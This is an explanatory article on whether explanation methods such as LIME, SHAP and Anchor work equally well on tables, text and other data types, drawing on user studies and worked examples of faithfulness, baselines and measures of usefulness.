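# Whether explanation methods that work on one type of data work on another

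## What it means for an explanation method to transfer

An explanation method gives an account of why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. Researchers build such methods because many accurate models, especially neural networks, reach their outputs through too many numerical steps for anyone to follow by inspection. The field is called explainable AI. Many of its methods need only the model's inputs and outputs, so in principle the same method can explain models of loan applications, film reviews and X-ray images. The question of transfer is whether it works equally well on each.

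*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested whether explanations helped people predict a model's outputs on tabular and text data. The participants, 32 undergraduates divided among five explanation methods, made predictions first without explanations and then with them. One model classified people by income from a table of personal records, and the other classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs on altered copies of one input, improved predictions of the income model by about 11 percentage points. On the film reviews, the improvement was about 1 point, too small to distinguish from zero in this experiment.

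The experiment does not establish that LIME works on tables and fails on text. Explaining why requires a few terms.

### Classifiers, inputs and kinds of explanation

Both models were classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of categories. One model's categories were "above $50,000 a year" or not, and the other's were "positive" or "negative". Classifiers learn from training examples whose categories people already know.

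An input's data type is its form, such as a table row or a sentence. Every row in a table has the same columns, such as age, education and weekly working hours, and a value in a given column means much the same in every row. A sentence has no fixed length, uses very few of the words in the language, and contains words whose meaning depends on their neighbours. Someone who learns that the income model gives weight to education can use that on the next row, which also has an education column, but someone who learns that "bittersweet" pushed one review towards positive may read fifty more reviews without seeing the word again.

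The type of data a model uses is separate from its task, which is what it predicts. Judging the sentiment of a review and finding the topic of an email are different tasks on the same data type, text. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) warn in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* that findings from one decision task may not generalise to others. A comparison between income records and film reviews changes both the data type and the task, so either could explain a difference in results.

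Explanations fall into a few families. The film-review examples below come from Hase and Bansal's experiment, and the income examples are invented to match. In the film examples, the attribution and the similar case are for the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", while the rule and the counterfactual are for "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". The classifier labelled both reviews positive.

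| Family | What it gives | On a film review | On an income record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution (LIME) | A score for each part of the input, for its influence on the output | "funny" and "moment" count towards positive; "sucks" counts against, with a weight of −0.23 | Education +0.15, weekly hours −0.05 |
| Rule (Anchor) | An if-then condition under which the output very probably stays the same | If "bittersweet" is present, the output stays positive | If the person is married and has a degree, the output stays "above $50,000" |
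| Example-based explanation | A similar case, either a training example or a learned typical case | Another review, which calls its film "a perfectly acceptable widget" | The record of a similar person |
| Counterfactual input | An edited input that gets a different output | "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events" comes out negative | The same person with ten fewer weekly hours comes out below the line |

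### Four claims under one word

"This method transfers from tables to text" can mean that the method runs on text, that its explanations are still faithful on text, that they still help people, or that the method keeps its rank among competing methods. These claims need different evidence, and any of the first three can hold while the next one fails.

Whether a method runs on a new type of data is the easiest question to settle, though getting it to run can take work. Hase and Bansal had to rebuild two image recognition methods to use them on text and tables. But a method that runs can still explain a model poorly. *Integrated Gradients* is a feature attribution method that uses the model's gradients, which measure how sharply the output responds to small changes in each part of the input. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as usable for image classification,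 text generation and questions about pictures, but criticizes gradient-based attributions as superficially faithful and unstable when the input changes.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes, whether or not it helps anyone. Liao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, list it among the criteria that depend on the model rather than on the reader. A small invented case shows how a method can run and still lose it. Suppose a review classifier gives a probability of "positive" of 0.5 for an empty text, 0.4 for "not", 0.1 for "bad" and 0.8 for "not bad". Taken singly, "not" lowers the probability by 0.1 and "bad" lowers it by 0.4, so adding the two effects predicts 0 for "not bad". The classifier's actual output is 0.8. No set of separate word scores can fit all four outputs, because the effect lies in the combination.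 On a table whose model roughly adds up its columns, the same method could be nearly exact. (Columns can combine in awkward ways too, so this is a fact about particular models more than a law about text.)

A faithful explanation may still help nobody. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict the outputs of a simulated classifier of time series, which are measurements plotted over time. The explanations highlighted stretches of each curve. Because the researchers had built the classifier, they could make the highlighting exactly right, but even then only some participants predicted well above chance. The study shows that faithfulness does not guarantee understanding, but it used one artificial task, so we cannot infer from it how common the failure is.

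Hase and Bansal's participants saw an explanation of the "bittersweet" review and then had to predict the output for an edited copy, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". Only 7 of 13 responses gave the correct answer, which was negative, and no explanation method improved on what people had managed unaided. Anchor's rule concerned a word that the edit had removed, so it could be true of the original review and still not help participants predict the output for the copy.

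A method's rank depends on the other methods it is compared with. If method P adds 10 points on tables and Q adds 6, while on text P adds 3 and Q adds 5, then P helps on both but ranks first only on tables. A method can also stay first on a type of data where no method helps much. In Hase and Bansal's estimates, LIME ranked first of five methods on tabular data and fourth on text, but the margins of error are wide enough that the order on text could be due to chance.

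"Transfer" can also refer to a person's understanding, a use that is easy to confuse with these. *Transferable XAI* (2026) concerns people who apply what they learned about one model to a second model with a different prediction task. In a formative study with 16 university students, participants who had an explanation only for the first model overgeneralised it. One multiplied out the first model's factors to judge cases for the second, where the factors were different. In this use of the word, the explanation method may be the same throughout.

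Researchers who propose explanation methods and developers who use them depend on different claims about transfer. Researchers like to advertise their new methods as general, and they benefit from doing so. *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025), a literature review, attributes the wide adoption of model-agnostic methods, which work with any kind of model, to their adaptability across contexts and model designs. That adaptability guarantees only that a method will run. A developer who takes LIME from a toolkit and applies it to a text classifier because it has worked well on tables is assuming that it will help people there too. Liao and colleagues report that practitioners struggle to choose among techniques. A good record on other data gives them an easy way to decide.

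*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) includes auditors and managers in the growing group of people who use explanations. An auditor checking whether a lending model relies on a forbidden factor needs faithfulness above all, because a clear explanation that misdescribes the model could lead the auditor to approve one that breaks the rules. Liao and colleagues similarly suggest that an engineer looking for faults may insist on faithfulness, whereas a layperson may give up some of it for brevity.

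### Usefulness as a gain, transfer as a comparison of gains

Whether a method helps people is the claim that most needs a careful definition. Usefulness here means the measured gain in a person's performance from adding an explanation, compared with the same situation without it:

gain = performance with the explanation − performance without it

The subtraction matters because models are easier to predict on some data types than on others, even without explanations. Hase and Bansal's participants, when shown no explanations, correctly predicted the output of the tabular income model about 71% of the time and that of the film-review model about 63% of the time. Even if every explanation had been useless, accuracy with explanations would still have been about 8 points higher for the income model.

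Transfer of usefulness is then a comparison of two gains:

difference = (gain on tables) − (gain on text)

Statisticians call such a difference between differences an interaction. If a method raises accuracy from 70% to 80% on a table and from 60% to 70% on text, the interaction is zero and the method's usefulness has transferred fully, even though people still do better with the table. If the gains are 10 points on the table and 4 on text, the method helps with both but less with text, so the answer to whether a method transfers is often a number.

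The meaning of a gain depends on the comparison condition. Truss and colleagues showed 128 people seven explanation graphics, with and without an accompanying text written by a language model. The text raised self-rated understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale. Because both conditions included the graphics, this result shows what the text added but not whether the graphics themselves helped anyone.

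Gains from practice can also be mistaken for an effect of the explanations. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) points out that people's scores can change simply because they do a task twice, and that only a control group can separate this from the effect of the treatment. Hase and Bansal had each participant predict the same items before and after seeing explanations, but no group repeated the test without explanations, so some of the 11 points may come from practice. An advantage of comparing gains is that subtracting one from the other cancels the practice effect, assuming practice raises scores equally on both data types.

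The most common mistake in judging transfer is failing to test the difference between the two gains. A researcher finds a statistically significant gain on tables but not on text, and reports that the method works on one and not the other. Gelman (2005), in *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"*, gives an example. One experiment estimates an effect of 25 and another an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10 (the standard error measures how far an estimate would typically stray by chance). The first result is clearly significant and the second is not. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14. Because the difference is barely larger than its standard error, it is weak evidence that the two effects differ.

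Makin and Orban de Xivry recommend comparing the two effects directly in a single test, but researchers often don't. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* examined 200 articles that claimed a difference between the sexes. In 111 of them, the researchers had tested females and males separately and treated a result that was significant in only one sex as evidence of a difference. The same mistake is easy to make when comparing data types. The LIME result can fairly be summarized as "works on tables" and "not shown to work on text", but these summaries don't establish whether the two gains differ or are equal, because an imprecise estimate is compatible with either.

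### Few participants, and few kinds of participant

Estimates are imprecise partly because tests with people are scarce. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database and could confirm a human study in 128 of them, or 0.7%. Their search relied on certain phrases in titles and abstracts, so it must have missed some human studies. They note that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share to only 7%.

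Existing studies tend to be small. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reports that 121 user studies had between 3 and 680 participants each, with a mean of 95, and that 81 of them had fewer than 100. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) gives an average of 34.5 for healthcare. These totals overstate the evidence on any single method, because experimenters divide participants among conditions. Testing five methods on two data types takes ten conditions, so 95 participants would average fewer than ten per condition. Hase and Bansal had 39 completed or partly completed tests across their ten conditions.

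Adding more participants of the same kind makes a study's estimates more precise, but it doesn't make up for having too few user groups, such as students, crowd workers or fraud analysts. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user studies and found that 69.1% had only lay users as their intended audience, while 68.2% drew conclusions about people or users in general. They also note that participants in a large sample can still be alike in the respects that matter. This is an obvious concern with crowd workers, who do small online jobs for pay. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) observes that they often aim to finish quickly, and so may spend less time with a system than its real users would.

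A study can have too few participants, too little variety among them, or both. Truss and colleagues had a fairly large sample of 128 participants, but recruited them all from one online platform. A hospital study with four radiologists, four nurses and four administrators would cover three user groups, but its estimates for each group would be very imprecise. Hase and Bansal's experiment had both problems, since its few participants were all undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics.

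People's backgrounds can change how much they gain. In Truss and colleagues' experiment, the people with the least previous exposure to explanation tools gained the most from the added text. If the same is true of explanation methods, the gain measured on technically trained students could be very different from a loan officer's, and testing three hundred more such students would only make the estimate for students more precise.

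## What changes when a method moves from tables to text

Hase and Bansal's participants saw similar-looking LIME explanations for income records and film reviews, each a short list of items with weights, but the procedures behind them were different. LIME depends on altered copies of the input, and altering a sentence is not quite like altering a table row. The same difficulty applies to Anchor and SHAP, a feature attribution method based on game theory. Example-based explanations have the related difficulty of deciding when two inputs are alike. These difficulties give reason to expect a method to help more on one data type than on another, but only tests with people can show how much more.

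### LIME on a row and on a sentence

LIME rests on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of a single input. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) set out in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the method therefore counts altered copies close to the original more heavily when it fits its linear model, whose weights are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

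Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the altered copies. For each copy z, f(z) is the original model's output, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which parts of the input were kept. The linear model's prediction, g(z′), is a starting value plus a weight for each part kept. The factor π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original input. Ω(g) penalizes complicated explanations, and Ribeiro and colleagues use it to limit how many words can have a weight. Hase and Bansal set the limit at five features.

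The objective doesn't specify what counts as a part, how to alter the input or how to measure closeness. The public LIME software makes these choices separately for each data type. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) mathematically analyzes the effects of the default choices for tables with continuous columns, and *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) does the same for text.

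| Step | On a table row | On a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the parts | Whether each column's value is in the same range as in the original row, with four ranges per column | Whether each distinct word is present |
| Make altered copies | Pick a range at random for each column, then a value inside it | Pick a number of distinct words at random and delete every occurrence of them |
| Weight by closeness | Count the columns whose range has changed | Count the distinct words that have gone |
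| Fit a linear model | One weight per column | One weight per word |

When a table has a column for weekly work hours, LIME divides it into four ranges, each holding a quarter of the people in the data. A person who works 50 hours might fall in the top range. For each altered copy of that person's data, LIME picks one of the four ranges at random, so the hours stay in the top range in only about a quarter of the copies. The weight for hours is roughly the model's average output on those copies minus its average output on the rest. In text, a word's weight is high when the model's output on copies that keep the word is higher than it typically is on copies that keep other words.

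So LIME weights a column by comparing the person's value with other values the column could have, but it weights a word by comparing it with a gap. It never tries a different word in that gap, because it alters a text only by deleting words. This may be part of why LIME didn't help with the "bittersweet" review. It listed five words from that review, none with a weight larger than 0.04, to be added to a starting value of 0.91, which suggests that the output is hard to change. But the output became negative in Hase and Bansal's edited copy, which replaced three of those five words. Deleting "human" from a sentence can't show what the model will do with "devoid". On the income records, LIME's changes were more like those in the test, since both gave columns other real values.

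LIME also measures closeness differently on tables and text. On a table, a change from 50 hours to 90 doesn't count if both values are in the top range, but a one-hour change that crosses a boundary counts in full. On text, removing "not" counts no more than removing "the". With the default settings that the two analyses report, a row in which every column has changed range still has about half the weight of an unchanged row. A text that has lost half its words has about half the weight of the original, and one that has lost nine words in ten has about 2%. LIME's explanations are therefore less local for table models than for text models. Using ranges also means that two people whose values all fall in the same ranges get the same explanation, apart from random variation, even when the model gives them different outputs.

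LIME produces unrealistic inputs for both tables and text. In a table, it alters each column independently, so it ignores correlations and can create a record of a 19-year-old with thirty years of work experience. On text, it creates fragments that nobody would write. The explanation depends on the model's outputs for these unrealistic inputs.

Some results also depend on settings that a user may never check. Suppose a model is linear, one of its columns has values spread evenly from −10 to 10, and the row to explain has the value 1. Garreau and von Luxburg show that LIME's weight for the column is the model's coefficient multiplied by the average gap between the mean of the row's range and the means of the other ranges. With four ranges, the means are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. The row falls in the range with mean 2.5, so the gaps are 10, 5 and −5, which average about 3.3. With five ranges,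 the means are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. The row falls in the middle range, so the gaps cancel to zero and LIME would show the column as having no influence, however large its coefficient. When Garreau and von Luxburg changed from four ranges to five on a linear model with ten columns, every weight dropped to nearly zero.

Text has no ranges to choose, so this fault cannot occur there. But both analyses found weights that changed sign when the researchers changed how quickly π(z) falls with distance. In one review, the word "came" counted against the output at one setting and in favour of it at another. For a linear text model under simplifying assumptions, Mardaoui and Garreau found that a word's weight is about 1.36 times the model's coefficient multiplied by the word's value in the model's input. That value is higher for words that are frequent in the text and rare elsewhere. So LIME can produce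 sensible weights for a simple model on both data types, but its weights for columns and words are on different scales and have different faults.

### A combination that a linear fit misses

Separate word scores could not fit the outputs for "not bad", and a longer phrase shows what a linear fit reports in such a case. Take an invented model that scores a sentence 0.9 if it contains "good" without "not", 0.2 if it contains both, and 0.5 otherwise. The sentence to explain is "not very good". Deleting words from it gives eight versions, counting the full sentence and the empty one. An ordinary linear fit that treats all eight equally gives "good" a weight of +0.05, "not" −0.35 and "very" 0, with a starting value of 0.675. The model ignores "very", so four rows are enough to show all eight versions:

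| Words left, with or without "very" | Model's score | Linear fit | Error of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither "not" nor "good" | 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.175 too high |
| "good" | 0.9 | 0.725 | 0.175 too low |
| "not" | 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.175 too low |
| "not" and "good" | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.175 too high |

The fit misses every score by 0.175, and no other set of weights gives a smaller value of the squared error that LIME minimises. The weight for "good" also has the wrong sign for this sentence. A weight of +0.05 implies that deleting "good" would lower the score slightly, but deleting it would raise the score from 0.2 to 0.5.

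LIME itself draws the number of deletions evenly from one to three and gives more weight to copies with fewer deletions, so the eight versions don't count equally. With these defaults, the same model and sentence produce weights of about −0.41 for "not", −0.01 for "good" and +0.12 for "very". The weight for "very" is positive even though the model ignores the word. The copy without "very" still contains "not" and "good" and scores 0.2, the lowest of the three copies with one word missing, so the fit links the low score to the missing word. Mardaoui and Garreau show that, for models that check for particular words, the weights on irrelevant words shrink as the number of distinct words in a text grows, so this error matters most in very short sentences.

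Compare an invented income model that starts at 0.3, adds 0.25 for a degree, adds 0.15 for long hours, and ignores region. If each column has just two possible values, a linear fit over all eight combinations gives exactly 0.25, 0.15 and 0, with no error anywhere. The result is nearly as good for continuous columns. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that when a model adds up separate contributions from its columns, LIME's weight for a column depends only on that column's contribution. (The fitted outputs are then only approximate, because the fit treats every value outside the row's own range alike.)

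But a medical model working from a table could predict a 0.9 chance of recovery for patients who take a drug and have healthy kidneys, 0.2 for those who take it and have kidney disease, and 0.5 for those who don't take it. Its outputs follow the same pattern as the sentence model's, and a linear fit would miss each of them by 0.175. Learning such combinations obviously helps a text model handle negation, but whether a given model has learned them has to be checked. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing the user the result.

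### What "removing" a feature means

To score a feature's influence, every attribution method has to estimate what the model would have done without that feature. A trained model requires a complete input, so the method has to replace the feature with something else, and the explanation depends partly on the replacement.

Hase and Bansal faced this problem when they added importance scores to their prototype explanations. For a word, they replaced the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model with zeros and recorded how much the output changed. They could not do the same for a table, where every value means something. Zero weekly hours describes someone who isn't working, not someone whose hours are unknown. So for a table they compared the model's output with the average output over plausible values:

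importance of column j = f(x) − E[f(x with column j filled in)]

Here f(x) is the output for the actual row, and E is an average over possible values of column j, weighted by how probable each is given the rest of the row. The probabilities came from a separate statistical model fitted to the training data.

An invented example shows how much the result depends on the replacement values. An income model scores people 0.8 if they work more than 45 hours a week and 0.4 otherwise, and we want to explain its score for a manager who works 50. Suppose the replacement values come from people with similar records, 75% of whom work more than 45 hours. The model's average output is then 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7, so the importance of hours is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. If the values come instead from the whole population, of whom only 25% work that much, the average drops to 0.5 and the importance triples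 to 0.3, even though the model and the person are the same.

SHAP requires this choice many times, because it adds features one at a time and scores each by the average change in output when it is added, taken over every possible order. On "not very good", with deletion as the meaning of absence, the empty sentence scores 0.5. Adding "good" before "not" raises the score from 0.5 to 0.9, and adding it after "not" lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.2. The average of +0.4 and −0.3 is +0.05. Adding "not" changes nothing if it comes before "good" and lowers the score by 0.7 if it comes after, so its average is −0.35. The SHAP values sum to −0.3, exactly the difference between the scores of the empty sentence and the full one. In this respect SHAP is tidier than the linear fit, but it gives the same weights, and the +0.05 for "good" still resembles neither of the two effects it averages.

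The starting point of 0.5 is called the baseline, and SHAP constructs it differently for each data type. On text, the SHAP software usually swaps absent words for a placeholder token. On a table, it replaces absent values with values from a sample of other rows, called the background data, and averages the outputs. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish three meanings of absence: replacing features with a single fixed reference, such as the placeholder; averaging over values from a reference group, such as the background data; and averaging over values that fit the features still present, as in Hase and Bansal's table scores. The last two are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent, which is why they gave 0.3 and 0.1 for the manager. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every feature attribution method makes assumptions,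 and recommend that researchers report theirs.

A report that used "SHAP on both data types" may therefore have compared words with a placeholder and column values with a population average. Twelve columns have 4,096 combinations of present and absent features, but 100 pieces of text have about 10³⁰, so for long inputs the software works with groups of features instead. This shortcut also differs between the data types, since the software groups neighbouring words in a text and correlated columns in a table.

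### Rows that contain both text and numbers

Many real records mix text and table data. An advertisement for a flat, for example, has a price, a number of bedrooms and a written description. Burton and Al Moubayed (2023), in *SHAP Explanations for Multimodal Text-Tabular Models*, studied how SHAP behaves on such records. They used nine datasets, including job advertisements, wine reviews and film records, and combined the text and table columns in several ways. In one, they trained a text model and a table model separately and took a weighted average of their outputs, giving the text model a weight of 25%, 50% or 75%. In another, a stacked model, they fed both outputs and the original table columns into a further model. In the last, they wrote the whole row as text, in the form "Runtime (Minutes): 98 | Rating: 6.8", and gave it to a language model.

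Writing a table row out as text lets the text version of SHAP run on it unchanged, but the software treats the numbers as words. It can split a number into pieces and remove only some of them. In one film record, removing a group of neighbouring pieces turned a runtime of 98 minutes into 8. The software also gave scores to colons and column labels, which are the same in every row and so cannot explain why one row's output differs from another's. Burton and Al Moubayed wrote a version that replaces removed words with a placeholder and removed table values with values sampled from background data, before writing the row out as text for the model.

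They explained 100 rows from each dataset with each of four language models, and compared how the explanations ranked the features. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 when as many pairs of features agree as disagree, and −1 for opposite orders. The average τ between the stacked model and the all-text model was 0.25, so the two put roughly 62 of every 100 pairs of features in the same order, compared with 50 by chance. Changing the language model affected the rankings less, with average τ between 0.69 and 0.75.

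The way of combining text and tables also affected which features mattered more. The all-text model gave text features more importance than table features on average, while the stacked model leaned slightly towards table features. Burton and Al Moubayed suggest that the stacked model does this because it uses the table columns twice. The weighted average with a 75% share for the text model favoured text more than the all-text model did, with a median difference of 0.22 compared with 0.15, though both figures varied widely between datasets.

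Some of these differences may come from the models rather than from instability in SHAP. Different ways of combining text and numbers produce different models, which may rely on different features, and a faithful explanation should then change too. The two ways of explaining the all-text model give a cleaner comparison, because the trained model and the rows stayed the same and only the rule for removing features differed. The average τ between them was 0.46, which means that about 73 in 100 pairs of features were in the same order. Treating "98" as a piece of text instead of a number was enough to reorder a good part of the explanation. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show which ordering would have helped people more.

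### Rules and similar cases

On text, an Anchor rule is a set of words that must stay in place while other words change. By default, at least 95% of the altered copies must get the same output as the original. If scores below 0.5 count as negative, keeping only "not" or only "good" from "not very good" would preserve the negative output half the time. Keeping both preserves it every time, so Anchor would return "not" and "good" together, a combination that word weights cannot express.

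The scope of Anchor's guarantee depends on how the words outside the rule are changed. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) points out that the method's original description and its public software change them differently. The description replaces them with similar words that have the same grammatical role. By default, the software instead gives each word a 50% chance of being replaced with a placeholder for an unknown word. The first procedure tests whether the output stays the same when the wording changes, and the second tests whether it stays the same when words are missing. Tables have no natural placeholder. The rule holds some columns at their values or within a range, and the other columns must be filled with real values, so the guarantee depends on where those values come from.

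Rules about words also apply to fewer new cases. Lopardo and colleagues give the example of a restaurant review whose classification stays positive 97% of the time if the words "great", "not", "bad" and "fine" remain, but only 12% of the reviews contain all four. They also prove that, for linear text classifiers, a simplified version of Anchor favours words whose coefficients are large after being multiplied by a factor that grows with the word's rarity. A rare word can therefore displace a common one with a somewhat larger coefficient, so the rule applies to even fewer texts.

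Example-based explanations depend on a measure of similarity. In Hase and Bansal's prototype method, a neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, and the similarity between an input and a prototype is e^(−d²), where d is the distance between their lists. The model gives an input the category of its nearest prototype. The formula is the same for text and tables, but readers never see the lists. They can compare two income records column by column, but they may find nothing to compare in two reviews. For example, the nearest prototype to the "bittersweet" review praised a first-time director's handling of his screenplay, and no word in the "bittersweet" review passed the threshold for being listed as important, so readers had to guess what the two had in common.

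This method also replaces part of the model it explains, and accuracy fell from 83.5% to 81.9% on the income records and from 80.9% to 80.6% on the reviews. Comparing its usefulness with LIME's therefore means comparing explanations of slightly different models.

For counterfactual inputs, Hase and Bansal chose the altered copy that reversed the model's output with the fewest edits, and used distance between the model's internal representations only to break ties. An edit changed one word in a text or one column's value in a table row. Replacing "bittersweet" with "sappy" therefore counts the same as replacing one occupation with another, though a reader may see the first as a change in nuance and the second as describing a different person.

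### What the reader brings

People already know what most words mean, and Ribeiro and colleagues rely on this when they argue that explanations let people judge whether to trust a model. They trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of the messages held back from training. LIME then showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism category, but anyone can see that the word has nothing to do with atheism.

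Unlike a word, a column in a table may mean little to the reader. Garreau and von Luxburg illustrate LIME with a model of house prices, in which a low value of "LSTAT" raises the predicted price. LSTAT is the share of "lower status" residents, which an outsider could not guess from the name and might still find unclear once told. A loan officer who works with the same twelve columns every day would understand them much better, so words may have no advantage over columns when the readers are specialists.

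Familiarity can also mislead. A reader who sees a small positive weight on "good" is likely to accept it because it matches the word's meaning, even if the word lowered the score in that sentence. With an unfamiliar table column, the same reader can rely only on the explanation and may follow it more closely. Prior knowledge could therefore increase or reduce the gain on text.

Length matters too. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that no one can take in an explanation in which hundreds of features contribute, even if every weight is visible. An explanation with five weights covers nearly half the columns of a twelve-column table, but only one in forty of the words in a review with two hundred distinct words. The small effects of the omitted words may add up to more than the effects of those five. The weights also become less dependable, since Mardaoui and Garreau's guarantee that LIME's results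 stabilize requires a number of altered copies that rises steeply with the number of distinct words.

A highlighted part of an image is harder to interpret than a highlighted word, because it shows where something mattered to the model but not what it was. LIME divides an image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, greys patches out instead of deleting them, and highlights those that count towards the output. If a highlighted patch covers a dog's ear, the model may have responded to the ear's shape, its colour or the texture of the fur, and the reader has to work out which. No selection of patches can explain an influence that is spread across the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro".

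## Choosing a measure of usefulness

Whether an explanation helps someone depends on what they are trying to do. Researchers usually measure one of three outcomes: which explanation people prefer, how well they predict the model's output, or how well they make their own decisions with the model's help. Only the last two measure performance, but researchers often use preference as a substitute.

These outcomes can conflict even when the data type stays the same. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) measured all of them on photographs of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on a plate, and was right 75% of the time. Its explanations showed either four similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognized. In one experiment, 183 crowd workers predicted the AI's answer. In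 another, 102 gave their own answer, and 65 of them saw the AI's answer with an explanation.

| Outcome | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by people predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by people making their own decisions | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

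Most people who had to predict the AI's decisions preferred the similar plates, while most people who had to decide for themselves preferred the ingredient list. Yet the second group caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with the ingredient list. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that predicting forces people to study an explanation, while people making a decision can skip it. In a third study, 8 of the 11 people who made the same decisions while thinking aloud preferred the similar plates. Thinking aloud probably made them pay more attention.

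The researchers repeated both online experiments and got the same main results. They used only one simulated AI and one kind of photograph, so we can't tell how often such disagreements occur. Still, a fair test of transfer needs the same measure on both data types. If one study finds that people prefer LIME on text and another finds that LIME doesn't improve decisions on tables, the difference could come entirely from using different measures.

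### Which explanation people prefer

*How Can I Explain This to You?* (Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues, 2020) compared preferences across four data types, with one dataset and one neural network for each. One network named the object in a small picture, another judged whether a tweet was positive or negative, a third recognized a spoken word, and the fourth classified heartbeats from a recording of the heart's electrical signal. The researchers left out tables because people usually model them with linear models or decision trees, which are easier to interpret directly.

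They tested six methods. Besides LIME, Anchor and SHAP, they included saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input where a small change would most affect the output, and Grad-CAM++, which uses a late layer of the network to highlight broader regions. The sixth was an example-based method that shows the training items whose responses in the network are most similar to the input's.

In each question, a crowd worker saw an input, the network's output and two explanations chosen at random, and picked the better one. The researchers excluded people who answered too fast to have read the questions or who failed too many check questions, which left 4,970 choices by 455 people. The table shows how often people chose each method when it was one of the two shown. The 95% margins of error are between 2.5 and 5.3 points.

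| Method | Images | Text | Audio | Heart signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 89.6% | 43.7% | 70.9% | 84.8% |
| LIME | 47.7% | 70.4% | – | – |
| SHAP | 33.7% | 59.9% | 34.7% | 32.8% |
| Anchor | 38.9% | 25.8% | – | – |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8% | – | 48.1% | 42.0% |
| Saliency maps | 39.4% | – | 46.1% | 40.4% |

The dashes mark combinations that the researchers excluded because the method was hard to adapt.

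A method's win rate depends on which methods it is compared with, so a higher win rate for LIME on text than on images does not by itself show that LIME transfers poorly. Every choice has one winner and one loser, so each column averages 50% however good or bad the explanations are. Suppose people choose method P over Q 90% of the time and over R 50% of the time, on both images and text. If P is compared with Q and R equally often on images, it wins 70% of the time. If it is compared only with R on text, it wins 50% of the time, even though people's preferences are the same for both types of data.

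On text, LIME was compared with Anchor, SHAP and examples. On images, it was also compared with saliency maps and Grad-CAM++. It was compared with each method equally often, so its 47.7% on images is an average over five methods. Its average over the three methods also used on text could be anywhere from about 13% to 80%, depending on how it did against the other two. LIME might therefore have done better or worse on images than on text against the same three methods.

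The same arithmetic shows that examples were less popular on tweets than on images. Even if people always chose examples over saliency maps and Grad-CAM++ on images, examples must have won at least (5 × 89.6 − 200) / 3, or about 83%, of the choices against the other three methods. On text, they won 43.7% against those three. Jeyakumar and colleagues observed that the nearest training images usually showed the same kind of object in a similar position, whereas the nearest tweets could seem unrelated.

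Participants also had to choose between two explanations and couldn't answer that neither helped, so one method would win even if all of them were useless. The win rates are therefore evidence only about how the methods rank.

A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), the conference that published the paper, objected that the question measures which explanations people agree with. Jeyakumar and colleagues give the example of a network that recognizes aeroplanes by the sky around them. An accurate explanation will highlight the sky, but people may prefer one that highlights the aeroplane. Most people can say which words in a tweet sound positive, but few can say which part of a heartbeat should matter. A method can therefore win on text because it matches common sense, and on heart signals because its display is easy to look at.

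Another reviewer pointed out that different colours or finer highlighting might have changed the results. The researchers had to design some of the displays themselves, such as a video in which a bar moves along the sound wave as the recording plays. Other methods came with displays their developers had made. The preferences are therefore for a method together with its display, and the display can change with the data type.

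Preferences vary between user groups too. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* reports a 2026 survey of students and research staff about explanations of image models. People who had used explanation methods before leaned towards ProtoPNet, while those who hadn't used them preferred ACE. People's favourite explanations can also be worse than others on some measures of performance. The 30 participants in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) liked explanations in words best. They followed bad advice less often with these than with maps of important features, but made more mistakes in a row than with decision trees.

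### How well people predict the model

Tests of prediction measure simulatability, which is how well a person can predict what a model will output. Hase and Bansal used two kinds. In their forward simulation test, people predicted the output for new inputs, in four phases:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with the true category and the model's output, but no explanations.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
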